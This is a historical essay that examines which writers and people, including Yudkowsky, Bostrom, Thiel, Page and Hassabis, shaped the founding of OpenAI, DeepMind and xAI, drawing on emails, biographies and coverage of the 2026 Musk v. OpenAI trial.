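In *The Optimist*, her 2025 biography of Altman, Wall Street Journal reporter Hagey writes that Yudkowsky influenced Thiel, who backed DeepMind and talked to Altman about it. Altman may then have come to see AGI as a serious prospect, and DeepMind as the company to beat, without Yudkowsky persuading him directly.

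Some of this is on record, including Thiel's support for the Singularity Institute and his firm's investment in DeepMind. But funding the institute doesn't show which of Yudkowsky's arguments Thiel accepted. For that, and for the introduction that led to the investment, we depend on what people have told reporters.

Hagey's account of the conversations between Thiel and Altman also rests on interviews. The written record does show that the two men were close. In his June 2015 email, Altman offered Musk the same sort of part-time role at Y Combinator that Thiel had, adding that Thiel was by then "very involved". He also used Thiel's ideas when advising startup founders, telling them they would someday need "a monopoly (in the Peter Thiel sense)".

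Altman also wrote in the 2014 post that some "private (or recently acquired) companies" were making impressive progress towards AGI, and that the good ones were very secretive. He very likely had DeepMind in mind, since Google had bought it the month before. The remark fits Hagey's story, though anyone who followed technology news could have made it without talking to Thiel.

Altman and Musk repeatedly wrote about their worries over DeepMind, so its effect on OpenAI can be shown without interviews. If Hagey is right about the rest, Yudkowsky played a part in OpenAI's founding. But Altman need not have absorbed much of Yudkowsky's thinking this way. He could have learned from Thiel that DeepMind was ambitious and well funded, and drawn his own conclusions, without hearing why Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence would be so hard to control.

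### What the other founders credit

Greg Brockman left his job as chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe in 2015 and became OpenAI's first chief technology officer. He has traced his interest in AI to Alan Turing's 1950 paper on whether machines can think. In a 2016 blog post about how he came to OpenAI, he described a dinner in the summer of 2015 with Altman, Musk, Sutskever and others, where they discussed what kind of organisation could best make AI beneficial. He credited Altman and Musk with the vision.

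Brockman also had a LessWrong reading group at Stripe. This is the most direct of the founders' ties to Yudkowsky's writing, because the site was built on Yudkowsky's essays. The group predated OpenAI, so it could have made Brockman more willing to join. But Altman had already proposed the idea to Musk before that summer dinner, so the reading group is more relevant to why Brockman joined and helped build the lab than to who first thought of it. If Altman meant "the decision to start openai" to include everyone who agreed to take part, Brockman is a better candidate than Altman for the person Yudkowsky influenced.

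In November 2015, Brockman wrote to Musk about a draft announcement, saying he hoped to shift the conversation "towards being about humanity winning" rather than any one company. In March 2016, while checking answers for a Wired article, he said that many AI agents of roughly equal ability could keep a single bad actor in check. Yudkowsky's readers would have recognised the stakes for humanity, but Alexander had just attacked the idea of relying on many AIs to contain a bad actor.

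Sutskever had trained under Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and was working at Google when OpenAI recruited him. The 2015 emails show how badly the others wanted him. On the day of the launch, Musk was still asking whether Sutskever had given "a solid yes", and Altman replied that Sutskever had just given his word. The emails don't show who or what persuaded him. His answer to Alexander's essay comes closest to a statement of his views, and in it he discussed a fast takeoff as a possibility to plan for. In September 2017 he and Brockman told Musk that OpenAI existed partly to avoid "an AGI dictatorship". They said they shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, could create one, but they credited no writer for that fear.

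Even less survives from John Schulman, who was then finishing a doctorate at Berkeley. He was one of the eight people Musk congratulated by email on launch day. In a later email about salaries, Brockman wrote that DeepMind had offered "John", evidently Schulman, $250,000 a year. OpenAI had first offered its founding team $175,000 each. Schulman seems to have wanted this particular job, but he could have wanted it for the mission, the colleagues or the freedom to publish. He doesn't explain his choice in any of the 2015 emails.

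Musk gave the 2026 jury a different account of OpenAI's origin. Lopatto and Robertson (2026), who reported from the courtroom, quote him as testifying that OpenAI exists "because Larry Page called me a speciesist", referring to the Google co-founder. Musk also testified that he would have set up such a nonprofit with or without Altman and Brockman. If so, Yudkowsky could have been critical to Altman's decision but not to the lab's existence. But Musk was suing his co-founders and had a motive to present himself as indispensable. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the judge dismissed his claims after an advisory jury sided with OpenAI.

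### Yudkowsky's readers on the staff

According to Hagey, Thiel warned Altman over dinner in November 2023 that Yudkowsky had "programmed half the people in your company" to believe in his ideas. Thiel had helped fund Yudkowsky's institute, but by then he thought its influence was a danger to OpenAI. Employees of several AI companies have told Kevin Roose that Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel inspired their careers, which fits part of Thiel's claim.

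Thiel was surely exaggerating. When the board dismissed Altman later that month, most of the staff sided with him. People can fear AI and still prefer Altman to the directors who fired him, but a workforce half "programmed" by Yudkowsky would probably have been more divided. Roose can report that he keeps meeting such people and what they say influenced them, but not what share of the industry they make up.

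Even if Thiel had the proportion right, it would be weak evidence about why OpenAI was founded in 2015. OpenAI had a handful of researchers then and more than 700 employees in 2023, nearly all of whom joined after others had decided to start the lab. Without Yudkowsky, some of them might have become physicists or worked for another AI company. OpenAI would have hired other people, perhaps more slowly, and its staff would have argued less about safety, but its founders would still have had their reasons for setting it up.

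The two kinds of influence overlap in recruitment, because nobody starts a research lab without expecting to find researchers. Altman's first email to Musk estimated how many of the best ones he could get, and Musk wrote that December that "the whole point" of the announcement was to attract talent. If Yudkowsky had already persuaded many good young researchers that AGI mattered, he made the lab more practical to start. But in 2015 and 2016 the founders tried hardest to recruit established specialists in neural networks who had offers from Google, Facebook and DeepMind. The emails about hiring them cover pay, the mission and who else had agreed to come, and none of the founders suggested looking for candidates among LessWrong's readers.

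### What the silence is worth

The absence of Yudkowsky's name counts against Altman's claim only so far as the name would have appeared if the claim were true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a critical influence would have left his name somewhere in these documents 30% of the time, and that the name would have turned up 5% of the time anyway. Its absence then multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by

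0.70 / 0.95 ≈ 0.74,

so that someone who began at 50% should end at about 42%. If a critical influence would have left the name there 80% of the time, the multiplier is 0.20 / 0.95, or about 0.21, and the same person should end at about 17%.

For the emails, the lower figure seems nearer the truth. Altman was trying to interest Musk in a project, and a rival Musk already feared was a better argument than a list of the books and people that had influenced Altman. The lawyers then chose from the emails that survived, and neither side had anything to gain by proving what Altman had been reading. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Musk's attorney opened the trial by alleging that Altman and Brockman "stole a charity". Altman took the stand in May to answer that charge, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). OpenAI had earlier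 published emails of its own to show that Musk had questioned the nonprofit structure from the start.

Conversations leave even less of a record. Musk testified that he had many dinners in 2015 where people discussed AI safety, some of them with Altman, and the founders settled much of the plan over dinner or by phone. Someone at one of those dinners could have repeated one of Yudkowsky's arguments without naming him, or without knowing it was his.

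The blog is a different case, because Altman gave credit freely there. He named Ng, Sivo and Bostrom and thanked his readers individually, including the head of Yudkowsky's institute, so he was evidently not embarrassed by the association. If Yudkowsky's essays had changed his mind, he would probably have said so in the post where he set out his fears, but he recommended Bostrom instead. This is fairly good evidence that Bostrom did more than Yudkowsky, at least directly, to make Altman afraid of AI.

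But Altman said in 2023 that Yudkowsky had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI, not that Yudkowsky had frightened him. Several people took part in that decision, and the records show that Yudkowsky's ideas and associates were close to it, through Bostrom's book, Muehlhauser's comments and Brockman's reading group. That makes him a plausible contributing cause, but we have only Altman's word that he was critical, and even Altman's co-founders found his motives hard to understand. In September 2017, less than two years after the launch, Brockman and Sutskever asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and told him that the reasons he gave for wanting to be chief executive had changed.

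## What does Elon Musk say moved him to found AI labs?

Musk publicly recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* sixteen months before OpenAI existed and well before Altman did. But when he explains why he started a lab, he talks about Google. In April 2026 he testified that OpenAI exists because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, called him a "speciesist". The book could have made Musk afraid of AI without giving him any reason to build it, so his statements about why he fears AI should be judged separately from his statements about why he started a lab.

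### The book recommendation of August 2014

On 3 August 2014 Musk wrote on Twitter that Bostrom's book was "worth reading", that people needed to be "super careful with AI", and that it was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Pasick (2014), in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, also reproduces a second tweet from that day. In it Musk hoped that humans were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence" but thought it increasingly probable. (A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.)

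*What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (Newcomb, 2014) reported the next day that Musk had made these comments after reading the book. By October he wanted governments to start regulating AI, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over*. He said that HAL 9000, the murderous computer in the Space Odyssey films, would be "like a puppy dog" compared with what was possible. He had also recommended James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, a popular book on the same danger, for which Barrat had interviewed Yudkowsky.

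Musk recommended Bostrom's book but did not write that it had changed his mind, and he was interested in AI before he read it. He had already invested in Vicarious, a San Francisco company that hoped to match human intelligence in vision, language and movement, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk* noted at the time. By later accounts he had also invested in DeepMind and argued with Page about the danger of AI.

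The tweets still have an advantage over nearly everything he has said since, because he wrote them when he had no AI lab to promote and no lawsuit to win. They are good evidence that by the summer of 2014 he had read Bostrom and was worried about AI, but not that reading Bostrom caused the worry.

### The lunch with Demis Hassabis

In 2012 Hassabis visited Musk at the SpaceX rocket factory near Los Angeles, and they talked in the canteen. Journalists disagree about who brought up the danger of AI.

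In March 2017, Maureen Dowd opened a Vanity Fair article with the scene, and Taylor reposted her opening. In Dowd's version, Musk said that colonising other planets was the most important project in the world. Hassabis replied that he was working on the most important project, developing superintelligence. Musk answered that this was one reason to colonise Mars, since people would have a "bolt-hole" if AI turned on them. Hassabis, amused, said that the AI would simply follow them there.

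Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson gave a different account six years later in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (2023). In it, Musk said that a Mars colony might preserve human consciousness after a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation, and Hassabis told him to add AI to that list of threats. Musk said nothing for almost a minute, decided that Hassabis might be right, and invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work.

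The familiar story, in which Hassabis was the first to make Musk see that a rogue AI could follow people to Mars, combines two accounts. Dowd's account includes the pursuit to Mars, but in it Musk was already worried about AI. In Isaacson's, Musk is surprised, but Hassabis never mentions a pursuit. Dowd does not say which man gave her the dialogue. Isaacson quotes Hassabis directly, but only on how well he and Musk got on.

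Musk's lawyers later adopted something close to Isaacson's version. In his first lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in a California state court in February 2024, they wrote that Hassabis had emphasised the dangers of AI and that Musk had become "increasingly concerned" after the conversation. Musk's *Complaint* (2024) is not independent confirmation, because it copies whole phrases from Isaacson, some of them in quotation marks. But it does give Isaacson's version some support, because Musk put his name to it and had little reason to credit a rival with alarming him.

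If Isaacson is right, Musk learned to fear superintelligence from Hassabis, who was trying to build it. The risk writers may still have influenced Musk indirectly, since Hassabis had his own ties to the Singularity Summit. Neither Dowd nor Isaacson reports where Hassabis got the warning he gave Musk.

### The quarrel with Larry Page

Musk and Page were close friends, and Musk often slept at Page's house in Palo Alto. According to Isaacson, Musk raised the dangers of AI almost obsessively in their late-night conversations, and Page dismissed them. At Musk's birthday party in the Napa Valley, Musk argued that without safeguards AI might make humanity irrelevant or extinct. Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed people, since that would be the next stage of evolution and a conscious machine would be just as valuable as a conscious human. When Page accused him of being biased in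 favour of his own species, Musk replied, "Well, yes, I am pro-human."

Page was not alone in this opinion, since Yudkowsky had held something like it in 1998.

Accounts differ on when the party took place. Isaacson puts it in 2013, as does the 2024 complaint, which borrows from him. In *Ego, fear and money*, the New York Times reporters Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) put it in July 2015, at a three-day celebration of Musk's 44th birthday. In *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, Roytburg (2026) reports that Musk testified to a 2015 meeting.

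The year matters because Musk agreed to Altman's plan for the lab in June 2015. If Page insulted him that July, the insult may have made Musk more determined but cannot have started the project. If Page insulted him in 2013, Musk waited two years and tried several other things before founding a lab, so the insult cannot be the whole reason that OpenAI exists. The two men often argued about AI, so Page may well have used the word more than once, and Musk may have merged several evenings into one.

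Page has not commented, according to the TechCrunch article *At his OpenAI trial, Musk relitigates an old friendship*. His published remarks about Musk are older and affectionate. According to Fortune (2023), he told an earlier biographer that Musk was "kind of homeless" and would email to ask for a bed. He also told the interviewer Charlie Rose that he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity.

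The public account of the quarrel therefore comes largely from Musk, and his version is harsher than the one in the Times. He testified that Page thought it would be fine for AI to wipe out all humans so long as AI survived. The Times reporters describe Page predicting that people would merge with intelligent machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would then compete for resources until the best won. Someone frightened of AI might take that prediction to mean that Page would accept human extinction. Musk also testified that Page stopped speaking to him only after Musk had recruited Sutskever from Google, so by Musk's own account Page ended the friendship because of a hiring dispute.

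### From worry to a lab

Musk tried several other ways of influencing Google's AI before he co-founded OpenAI. When he heard at the end of 2013 that Google planned to buy DeepMind, he and Luke Nosek, a co-founder of PayPal, tried to raise the money to buy it themselves. Isaacson writes that they spent an hour on Skype in an upstairs closet at a Los Angeles party, trying to talk Hassabis out of the sale. "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry," Musk told him.

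After that failed, Musk joined a safety council that Google had agreed to set up. It met once, at SpaceX, and he decided it was worthless. He held dinners about how to counter Google, and says he urged President Obama in May 2015 to regulate AI. He also worked with Altman on an open letter calling for regulation. Hassabis heard about the letter and wrote to him that April. Musk replied, in an email quoted in the complaint, that good regulation might "accelerate AI in the long term", because a disaster without regulation could lead governments to ban the research. He may have been tactful because Hassabis ran an AI company, but the email doesn't read as if he wanted AI stopped.

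Nearly all of these moves were responses to Google and DeepMind. Hassabis told Fortune that DeepMind's sale to Google led Musk and Altman to join forces. Early in 2016 Musk wrote to his OpenAI co-founders that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news". He wrote this privately, within weeks of OpenAI's launch, so it is better evidence of his motives than anything he said ten years later.

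Fear of superintelligence could as easily have led Musk to campaign for a ban or pay for safety research as to start a lab. To found OpenAI, he also had to believe that somebody would build superintelligence anyway, that Google was the wrong company to do it, and that spreading the technology widely was safer than leaving it in a few hands. *Elon Musk's Billion-Dollar Crusade to Stop the A.I. Apocalypse* (pbokelly, 2017) quotes Dowd's 2017 report that Musk preferred to reach superintelligence first and then share it with everyone. Isaacson writes that Musk and Altman settled on many competing systems at a small dinner in Palo Alto, reasoning that the systems would keep one another in check. Musk can't have taken this plan from Bostrom, whose book warned that a race between developers would tempt them to skimp on safety.

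### The reasons for xAI

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 after his co-founders refused to fold the lab into Tesla. In March 2023 he told Isaacson that he couldn't "just sit around and do nothing" and needed to focus on making AI safe. "That's why I'm starting an AI company," he said, referring to xAI.

That same month he signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause on the most advanced AI, as TechCrunch pointed out in *Elon Musk's only expert witness at the OpenAI trial*. He could have sincerely wanted everyone to pause while preparing for the likelier case that nobody would. But he admitted to Isaacson that he was starting far behind OpenAI, so a pause for the leaders would have suited him.

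Isaacson, who was sympathetic to Musk and had unusual access to him, also saw motives that had little to do with extinction. Musk resented being left out of OpenAI after founding and funding it. He feared that Microsoft's and Google's chatbots would be infected with what he called the "woke-mind virus". He had also noticed that Twitter, which he now owned, held a store of human conversation that was very valuable for training chatbots.

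Musk's safety plan for xAI was to build a "maximum truth-seeking AI". He reasoned that it would want to understand the universe and would probably preserve humanity because humans are an interesting part of it. The argument is weak, because a curious machine might find something else more interesting, or might keep a few people for study. It also assumes that engineers can give an AI exactly the goal they intend, and Bostrom's book is largely about why that is hard. The plan reminded Isaacson of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, a comic novel Musk had loved as a boy, in which a giant computer works out the answer to life, the universe and everything.

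### What is left for the risk writers

| Person | Who connects this person with Musk | Musk's fear of AI | Musk's decision to build it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Musk, in 2014 | Musk recommended the book alongside his first widely reported warning | No claim |
| Yudkowsky | A Bloomberg reporter, in 2023 | The reporter wrote that he helped convince Musk | Altman may have meant this in 2023, but did not say so |
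| Hassabis | Isaacson in 2023, Musk's lawyers in 2024 | He warned Musk in 2012 | Indirect: he sold DeepMind to Google |
| Hawking and Joy | Musk's lawyers, in 2024 | They raised the same concerns earlier | No claim |
| Page | Musk, under oath in 2026 | None, since Musk was already worried | Musk calls his insult the reason OpenAI exists |

Bostrom is the AI risk writer Musk comes closest to crediting, but only for Musk's own fear of AI. Bostrom's book may have sharpened a worry Musk already had, or given him a respectable author to cite for it.

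Musk's lawyers wrote in the complaint that his concerns "mirrored" earlier ones raised by the physicist Stephen Hawking and by Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, but they did not say that he got them from either man. They quoted Joy's warning that "the future doesn't need us", from an essay he published in 2000. In that essay, Joy traced his unease to a 1998 meeting with Ray Kurzweil. The complaint's list therefore has an indirect link to the Singularity movement, through a man who was alarmed by Kurzweil's hopes.

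Musk doesn't mention Yudkowsky in any of these accounts. This matters for Altman's 2023 remark, which would make good sense if Altman meant that Yudkowsky had persuaded Musk. But Musk readily names his influences. He has publicly recommended two books on AI risk and often brings up Page. If Yudkowsky had been critical to his decision, he would probably have said so somewhere. He may have absorbed some of Yudkowsky's arguments from Bostrom or Barrat without caring whose they were.

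### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk told the Page story under oath for the first time on 28 April 2026, in federal court in Oakland, California. He was suing OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early investor, for turning a charity into a business, and sought more than $150 billion in damages. He testified for more than seven hours over three days.

The story of the quarrel with Page suited Musk's case, because he needed the jury to believe that he had given his money for a definite public purpose. According to a Reuters report published by Aaj TV as *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026), he asked after the insult what the opposite of Google would be and answered, "An open-source nonprofit". He accused OpenAI of giving up both open source and its nonprofit purpose. A story about reading Bostrom would have helped him much less, so it means little that the courtroom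 reporters quote him on Page, Obama and *The Terminator* but not on Bostrom or Yudkowsky.

Musk had told Isaacson about his quarrel with Page before he sued, so he did not invent it for the jury. Courthouse News' *Musk takes the stand in AI war against Altman* describes him as monotone for most of the first afternoon and most animated when he talked about Page.

OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, gave the jury another account in his opening statement. He said Musk had cared about beating Google, not about OpenAI's nonprofit status, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026). Savitt said Musk had wanted to own more than half of a for-profit company, and had stopped his quarterly donations of $5 million while the founders were still negotiating. Brockman testified that Musk had seemed open to Altman as chief executive but in the end "said people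 needed to know he was in charge", according to SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI’s Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*. Altman said Musk had wanted control to pass to his children when he died, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

Savitt did not dispute that Musk was afraid of AI. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* said Savitt's cross-examination tried to show that Musk's safety concerns "seemed to sharpen whenever someone else had the wheel". That pattern fits either a man using safety as a pretext or a frightened man who trusts nobody but himself. The witnesses against Musk were defendants with a lot of money at stake, and most of what they described happened in 2017 or later, which makes it poor evidence of what he wanted in 2015. Savitt did confront Musk, in front of PBS and other reporters, with 2015 emails about making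 the lab an ordinary for-profit company. Musk answered that he could have done so and chose not to.

His account was weakest on who did what. He told the jury that he "came up with the idea" of OpenAI, named it, and recruited its key people. Two years earlier his own lawyers had written that Altman had the idea and brought it to him, as the emails show. The complaint also put his donations at more than $44 million. At trial he put them at roughly $38 million, after an original pledge of $1 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Savitt asked whether anyone else had ever said that the Obama meeting was about AI safety. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* said that he repeatedly appeared dishonest as Savitt produced documents contradicting him. It also noted that he had once called members of OpenAI's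 safety team "jackasses".

xAI caused him more trouble. Musk argued that OpenAI could not be safe because it sought a profit, then conceded that xAI sought one too and said that such companies "can be socially beneficial". While the jury was out of the room, his lawyer tried to widen the case to the risk of human extinction. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers replied that it was "ironic" that Musk, "despite these risks", was creating a company in the same field. Her remark has no legal force, but it points to the gap in his story. If a profit-seeking lab under one man's control was the danger in 2015, he had to explain why his own was the remedy in 2023.

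The jury never reached that question. On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once and dismissed his claims. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explains that the jurors did not weigh the merits because they had to decide the time limit first. They also did not consider OpenAI's defence that Musk had tried to hire away its staff for a rival, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Musk promised to appeal and called Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

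With no finding on Musk's motives, the most useful witness to his sincerity may be Altman, whom he sued. In 2023, before the lawsuit, Altman told the journalist Kara Swisher that Musk was "a jerk" but said "I think he does really care" about what AI would do to humanity. Altman's remark supports the sincerity of Musk's fear, which hardly anyone disputes, but doesn't address why Musk wanted to run the lab.

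## What do DeepMind's founders say about the Singularity Summit and its circle?

DeepMind, the London lab that Musk and Altman wanted to counter, had three founders. Shane Legg had known people around the Singularity Institute for years when the lab was founded, and has reportedly credited both Yudkowsky and Kurzweil with shaping his views. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive, went to the Institute's 2010 Summit to find an investor, and he dates his interest in AI to his childhood. Mustafa Suleyman has talked mostly about the social problems that AI might solve or cause.

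### Two stories from Shane Legg

Legg has reportedly traced his serious interest in superintelligence to a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000 at Legg's workplace, almost certainly Webmind, a startup where Ben Goertzel was trying to build a thinking machine. Speaking to TIME in 2023, Legg instead credited Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. That autumn he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had formed his views around 2001, after reading Kurzweil.

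The stories are compatible, because Legg could have learned from Kurzweil when human-level AI might arrive and from Yudkowsky what might happen next. But he seems to have heard the talk and read the book within a year or two of each other, and more than twenty years later he may not be able to separate their effects on him. Goertzel is part of either story, because he was employing Legg at a company that was aiming for something like AGI before Legg gave him the name for it.

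When Yudkowsky gave the talk in 2000, he still wanted superintelligence as soon as possible, so Legg would have heard him urging people to build it. If the talk did lead Legg to co-found DeepMind, it had roughly the effect Yudkowsky wanted at the time, so Legg's story lacks the irony of Altman's remark about Yudkowsky.

Legg's interest in the mathematics of learning is older than either influence. In 1996 he wrote his master's thesis on Solomonoff induction, a theory of ideal prediction that considers every explanation a computer could run and gives more weight to the shorter ones. He did his doctorate in Switzerland under Marcus Hutter, who had built on the same theory to define AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfectly intelligent agent. In his 2008 thesis, "Machine Super Intelligence", Legg used a measure of intelligence that he and Hutter had devised. The score of an agent π is

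Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate, V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. An agent scores highly if it does well in a great many environments, and the simple ones count for most. Legg did not need Kurzweil or Yudkowsky for any of this. They are more likely to have persuaded him that such machines would exist in his lifetime and that their arrival would be dangerous.

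Legg also had a formal tie to the Institute's network before DeepMind existed. In *Machine super intelligence*, a notice for one of Legg's lectures, Wood (2009) mentions that he won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence when he finished his doctorate. In Despres's *Interview with Shane Legg*, Legg listed the safety of advanced AI among his current interests, alongside cognitive bias in financial markets. The interview is undated, but the mention of markets suggests 2008 or 2009, when he was moving from a research post in finance to one in neuroscience.

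### The Halloween scenario

The lecture took place on 31 October 2009 at Birkbeck College, London, before about fifty members and guests of a transhumanist group. The organiser described it two days later in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009), which is the best record from the time of what Legg thought just before he co-founded DeepMind.

On his last slide, Legg assumed that desktop computers in the early 2020s would do a thousand trillion operations a second. He also assumed that researchers would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward, and would have powerful algorithms that explained and reproduced "deep belief networks", a forerunner of today's deep learning. He concluded that many groups would then be working on brain-like AGI, and that some with promising results would get access to supercomputers a thousand times faster. A program almost as capable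 as a human on a desktop might become superintelligent on one of those, with unpredictable results. The problem was that "there will be no practical theory of Friendly AI" by then.

Legg did not expect Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's project for making AI benevolent, to be finished in time. His reasons for thinking AGI was near came from elsewhere, mainly computing trends and neuroscientists, who had told him they would understand the brain's reward system well before 2020.

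Wood considered two responses. People could try to shift research from AGI to Friendly AI, which he thought would be very hard because researchers worked independently all over the world. Or they could look for reasons to believe AGI would take longer, which he thought reckless. About a year later, Legg helped found DeepMind to build AGI.

Legg explained himself in June 2011, in the interview where he gave his 2028 forecast. Asked whether people should work out how to make AI provably friendly before attempting AGI, he called this a "chicken and egg issue". He said nobody agreed on what intelligence was or how a human-level AI would work, so any abstract analysis would be very shaky. One of Wood's readers had made the same point days after the lecture, adding that by the time anyone understood AGI well enough, it might be too late.

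Legg said in the same interview, when DeepMind was less than a year old, that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century", ahead of an engineered disease. He didn't know how likely it was to wipe people out within about a year of reaching human level, and offered "maybe 5%, maybe 50%". He also worried that once mainstream researchers took the danger seriously, large companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race. Legg shared much of Yudkowsky's fear but disagreed with him about the order of work. He had made a similar objection under one of Yudkowsky's essays in 2008, so he did not invent this reasoning to excuse the company.

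Hassabis and Legg met at University College London, where Hassabis had done his doctorate and Legg was a researcher. Sebastian Mallaby writes in *The Infinity Machine*, his 2026 history of DeepMind, that they bonded over a lecture Legg gave in 2009. It may have been the Halloween lecture, since Birkbeck is a few minutes' walk from their university, but Wood does not mention Hassabis, and Legg could easily have given a similar talk to his colleagues. If Mallaby is right, Hassabis probably heard the case for worrying about superintelligence from Legg months before the Summit, which would also explain how he came to warn Musk about it in 2012.

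### Hassabis's own list

In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published, Hassabis said he was inspired as a teenager by science fiction, books such as Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, and biographies of scientific heroes such as Alan Turing and Richard Feynman. He loved physics but was interested in too many big questions, and decided that the best way to tackle them all was to build a tool that would help scientists work faster.

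He had given a more detailed account in the 2022 Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Demis Hassabis*. As a junior chess player he tried to improve by asking how his brain came up with ideas and why it made mistakes. He also practised against early chess computers and wondered how anybody had programmed them. When he was about eleven or twelve he bought David Levy's *The Chess Computer Handbook*, which explained how it was done. His home computer wasn't powerful enough for chess, so he wrote a program that played Othello, a simpler board game, using the same search methods. At sixteen or seventeen he worked on Theme Park, a game that sold millions of copies, in which the simulated visitors reacted to whatever the player built.

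This list includes no AI risk writers and nobody from the Singularity movement. Founders often tidy up their life stories, but other people remember Hassabis's plan. Hodson's 2019 article *DeepMind and Google*, in the Economist's magazine 1843, quotes Charles Matthews, who taught Hassabis the board game Go at Cambridge. Matthews recalled that at twenty Hassabis had a view about what he needed in place before he could go into AI at the level he wanted. In 1997 Hassabis told a Japanese board-game master that he would one day build a program to beat the best human Go player, and in 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the very best. Matthews also believes that Hassabis started his own games company in 1998 simply to learn how to manage one.

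Hassabis told the Stanford audience that he would have found some way to work on AGI "in academia or wherever" if the company had failed. Nobody can test this claim, but it fits how he had spent the previous twenty years.

*Book review*, a LessWrong post about Mallaby's book, quotes his verdict that "Hassabis was never part of the Singularity crowd". It also reports that Hassabis identifies strongly with Ender Wiggin, the boy commander who decides a war between humans and aliens in Orson Scott Card's novel *Ender's Game*. Mallaby does think Hassabis shared one assumption with the Singularity crowd, that AI would be safest in a "singleton", Bostrom's term for a world in which a single agency makes the highest-level decisions. For Hassabis this meant gathering elite scientists in a secluded place to build superintelligence together. He could have taken the idea from Bostrom or heard it from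 Legg, but Mallaby describes the plan as a mixture of Ender's space station and the Manhattan Project. If the risk writers influenced Hassabis at all before 2010, they more likely influenced his thinking about how to build AGI than his decision to build it.

### San Francisco, August 2010

Hassabis needed money, and there were few British investors. He told the Stanford audience that he used to pitch those investors a business plan to first solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. "People were quite confused," he said.

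Peter Thiel was an obvious person to try, because anyone following the Singularity Summits in 2009 could have learned that he was a rich venture capitalist who wanted AGI sooner. Forbes' *The Transhumanists* (2009) reported on that October's Summit in New York, where more than 800 people paid to hear speakers including Thiel, who had given the Institute more than $100,000. According to Hodson, Thiel said in his talk that his biggest fear was not a robot uprising but that the Singularity would take too long to arrive, because the world needed new technology to avoid economic decline.

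Hodson writes that Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation to speak at the next Singularity Summit. Hassabis told Metz and colleagues that he prepared for a year for his meeting with Thiel. The two accounts may describe the same effort, and both have it starting at about the time he met Legg.

Legg had contacts in the Summit's circle, and according to *Book Review*, a Substack essay that retells Mallaby's version, he took Hassabis to the Summit. Both men spoke there, Legg on measuring machine intelligence and Hassabis in a talk called "A Systems Neuroscience Approach to Building AGI". Hassabis argued that some earlier researchers had gone wrong by trying to write down all the rules of thought, because the brain was too subtle for that. Others had gone wrong by wanting to copy the brain's wiring, which he compared to trying to understand Microsoft Excel by tearing open a computer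 and watching its transistors. He proposed copying the brain's general methods, such as replaying the day's experiences during sleep to learn from them.

The first slide of Hassabis's lecture had a blue swirl in the bottom corner and the name DeepMind, which had never appeared in public before. Hodson calls the lecture an "alibi", since Hassabis really wanted a minute with Thiel.

Hassabis spoke to Thiel at a cocktail party in Thiel's San Francisco town house, where there was a chessboard in the living room. According to Metz and colleagues, Yudkowsky introduced them. Hassabis had ranked second in the world at chess for his age as a boy, and he knew that Thiel loved the game, so he opened with chess rather than his company. Business Insider reports that he told Thiel the best players understood the unique strengths of the bishop and the knight, which move differently but have the same value.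 This interested Thiel enough that he agreed to meet the founders the next day. Thiel and his firm, Founders Fund, then invested £1.4 million, or roughly $2.25 million. Hodson puts the whole first round at £2 million, so they supplied 70% of it.

Hassabis is the only participant these accounts quote directly about the evening. He talks about chess and preparation, and does not mention Yudkowsky in the words that Metz and colleagues quote. Legg's part comes from Mallaby, who describes him as the link between Hassabis and Yudkowsky. Thiel's reasons for investing and later stopping also come from Mallaby. According to the LessWrong *Book review*, Thiel was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because hardly anyone else would, and by late 2012 he had stopped because DeepMind had become too expensive and, he thought, too mainstream.

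Thiel may not have been the strongest supporter of the DeepMind investment at his own firm. On a 2026 podcast, Mallaby credited Luke Nosek, a partner at Founders Fund, with championing it, according to Shortform's *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis* (2026).

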